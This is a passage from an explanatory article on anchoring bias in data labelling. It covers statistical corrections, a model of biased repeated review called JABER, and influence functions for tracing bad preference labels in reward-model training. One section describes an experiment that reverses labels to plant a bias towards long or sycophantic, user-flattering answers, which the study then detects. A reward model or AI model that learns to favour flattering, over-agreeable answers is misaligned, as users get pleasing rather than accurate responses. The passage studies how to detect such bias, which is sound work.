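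This test was on anchoring itself, with real annotators, and the correction moved the average in the right direction every time. It removed about two thirds of the shift for turkeys but only a fifth for plankton. One possible reason for the difference is that Schmarje and colleagues normally set δ to 0.1, because they thought a team would rarely be able to measure it precisely. In their own data, δ was about 0.1 for everyday objects but 0.58 for plankton.

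Correcting the average is also easier than correcting each item. In the later paper, the researchers fitted the correction to half of the objects they had labelled both with and without a proposal, and tested it on the rest. Judging by the table's figures for kitchen objects, it removed more than half of the average shift. But the typical distance between the two sets of votes on a single object fell by only about 9 per cent. Each object had at most a few dozen votes, so some of that distance is due to chance, which no correction could remove.

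The correction has no effect on a unanimous vote, so it cannot fix the most harmful result of anchoring, a wrong suggestion that everyone accepts. If all 11 people accept a suggestion, A is 1 and P is also 1, whatever δ is. The simplified version also leaves the share at 100 per cent, because there are no other votes to scale up. CleverLabel also blends each image's votes with the usual pattern of confusion between classes, which softens unanimous labels whether or not they are correct.

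Schmarje and colleagues report up to 29.8 per cent better labels at 30 per cent lower cost, but these benchmark results come from simulated annotators who followed the formula. With real annotators, corrected labels often matched the reference slightly less well than the same number of unaided labels, so whether the method is worthwhile depends on how much time suggestions save. Where no bias is acceptable, Schmarje and colleagues recommend using suggestions with the correction only if they make labelling at least about three times as fast. Annotators in the later paper were only about twice as fast with suggestions.

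### Models of annotator error

Other statistical models estimate the true labels without using any unaided labels. The classic example, the Dawid–Skene model, estimates the true labels and each annotator's error rates together. The calculation can start from the majority vote, score each annotator against it, give the more accurate annotators more weight in the next vote, and repeat until the results settle. The basic model assumes that, given the true label, annotators make mistakes independently.

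Anchoring breaks that assumption. If most reviewers accept the same wrong suggestions, the calculation will treat those suggestions as true and score the reviewers who rejected them as unreliable, so the best reviewers could get the least weight.

Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) prove in *JABER* that having people repeatedly review one label can strengthen confidence in a wrong answer. In their model, a reviewer approves a right label with probability σ(w) and a wrong one with probability σ(−w), where w measures how well reviewers can tell the difference. A shared bias of size d towards the label changes these probabilities to σ(w + d) and σ(−w + d). If d is greater than w, reviewers approve a wrong label more than half the time, and someone who treats each approval as independent evidence will become increasingly certain that it is right.

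For example, suppose reviewers approve right labels 80 per cent of the time and, without a shared bias, wrong ones 20 per cent of the time. Each approval then appears to multiply the odds that the label is right by four, so a label that starts with odds of 4 to 1 reaches 4,096 to 1 after five approvals in a row. But if d is exactly 2w, reviewers also approve the biased wrong label 80 per cent of the time, the same rate as for a right label with no bias, and repeated reviews can't separate the two cases. If the chance of a shared bias was initially 30 per cent, a calculation that allows for it would settle at a probability of about 90 per cent that the label is right, however many reviews the team collected.

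A fresh label can resolve the doubt if the shared bias affects it more or less, relative to its reliability, than it affects a review. A label from someone who hasn't seen the suggestion would normally meet this condition, but a second person's review of the same suggestion would not.

The JABER procedure uses this model to decide whether to ask for another review, get a fresh label, send the item for a final ruling or stop. It minimises total cost, so it doesn't always reduce errors. In one simulation where a wrong label cost as much as 80 reviews, JABER accepted wrong labels in 4.5 per cent of cases, compared with 15.2 per cent for a calculation that ignored shared bias. When a wrong label cost as much as 20 reviews, JABER did worse, at 26.4 per cent compared with 22.1. The simulations gave JABER the exact strength of the bias, which a real team would have to estimate from unaided labels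 or planted errors. Yang and colleagues tested JABER on simulated judgements and language models, but not on people who had seen a suggestion.

### Tracing bad preference labels

Planted errors are harder to design for comparisons of language model answers, because there is often no agreed right choice. Influence functions offer another way to look for biased labels. They estimate how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied them to reward models. For each comparison in the training data, they calculated

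influence = −gᵥᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the reward model's loss on that comparison, gᵥ is the gradient of its loss on a small trusted set, and H describes how the training loss curves around the trained model. A gradient shows how the loss changes as the model's parameters change. If the influence is positive, giving the comparison more weight would make the reward model worse on the trusted set, so its label is worth checking.

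In the main experiment, Min and colleagues reversed labels in a public dataset to insert a bias towards either long answers or sycophantic ones, which flatter the user or agree too readily. They changed 6.6 per cent of 15,000 comparisons to favour the longer answer and, in a separate test, 4.2 per cent to favour the more sycophantic one. The trusted sets contained 2,629 comparisons in which the better answer was short and 171 in which it was not sycophantic.

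A randomly chosen reversed label had a higher influence score than a randomly chosen unreversed one 80 per cent of the time for length and 71 per cent for sycophancy. Other scoring methods reached about 60 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing. As few as 50 trusted comparisons were enough, but they had to resemble the training data. With trusted comparisons from another dataset, the figure fell to 62 per cent.

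Min and colleagues also searched the original dataset, without reversing any labels. People who checked the 100 most suspicious comparisons judged 47 to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random. They considered 38 of the suspicious labels correct and the other 15 ties, so reversing every flagged label would introduce nearly as many errors as it fixed. Retraining the reward model after reversing flagged labels improved its accuracy on the trusted sets, but the researchers had used those same sets to find the labels.

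The experiment doesn't show whether influence functions can find anchored labels. Long answers share an obvious feature, but the answers an AI's verdict favoured may share little except the verdict, which the training data might not record. The trusted comparisons would also have to come from people who had not seen the verdict. A team could test the method by hiding the verdict from raters on a random half of the comparisons. If influence scores can detect anchoring, more of the flagged labels should come from the half where raters saw the verdict.
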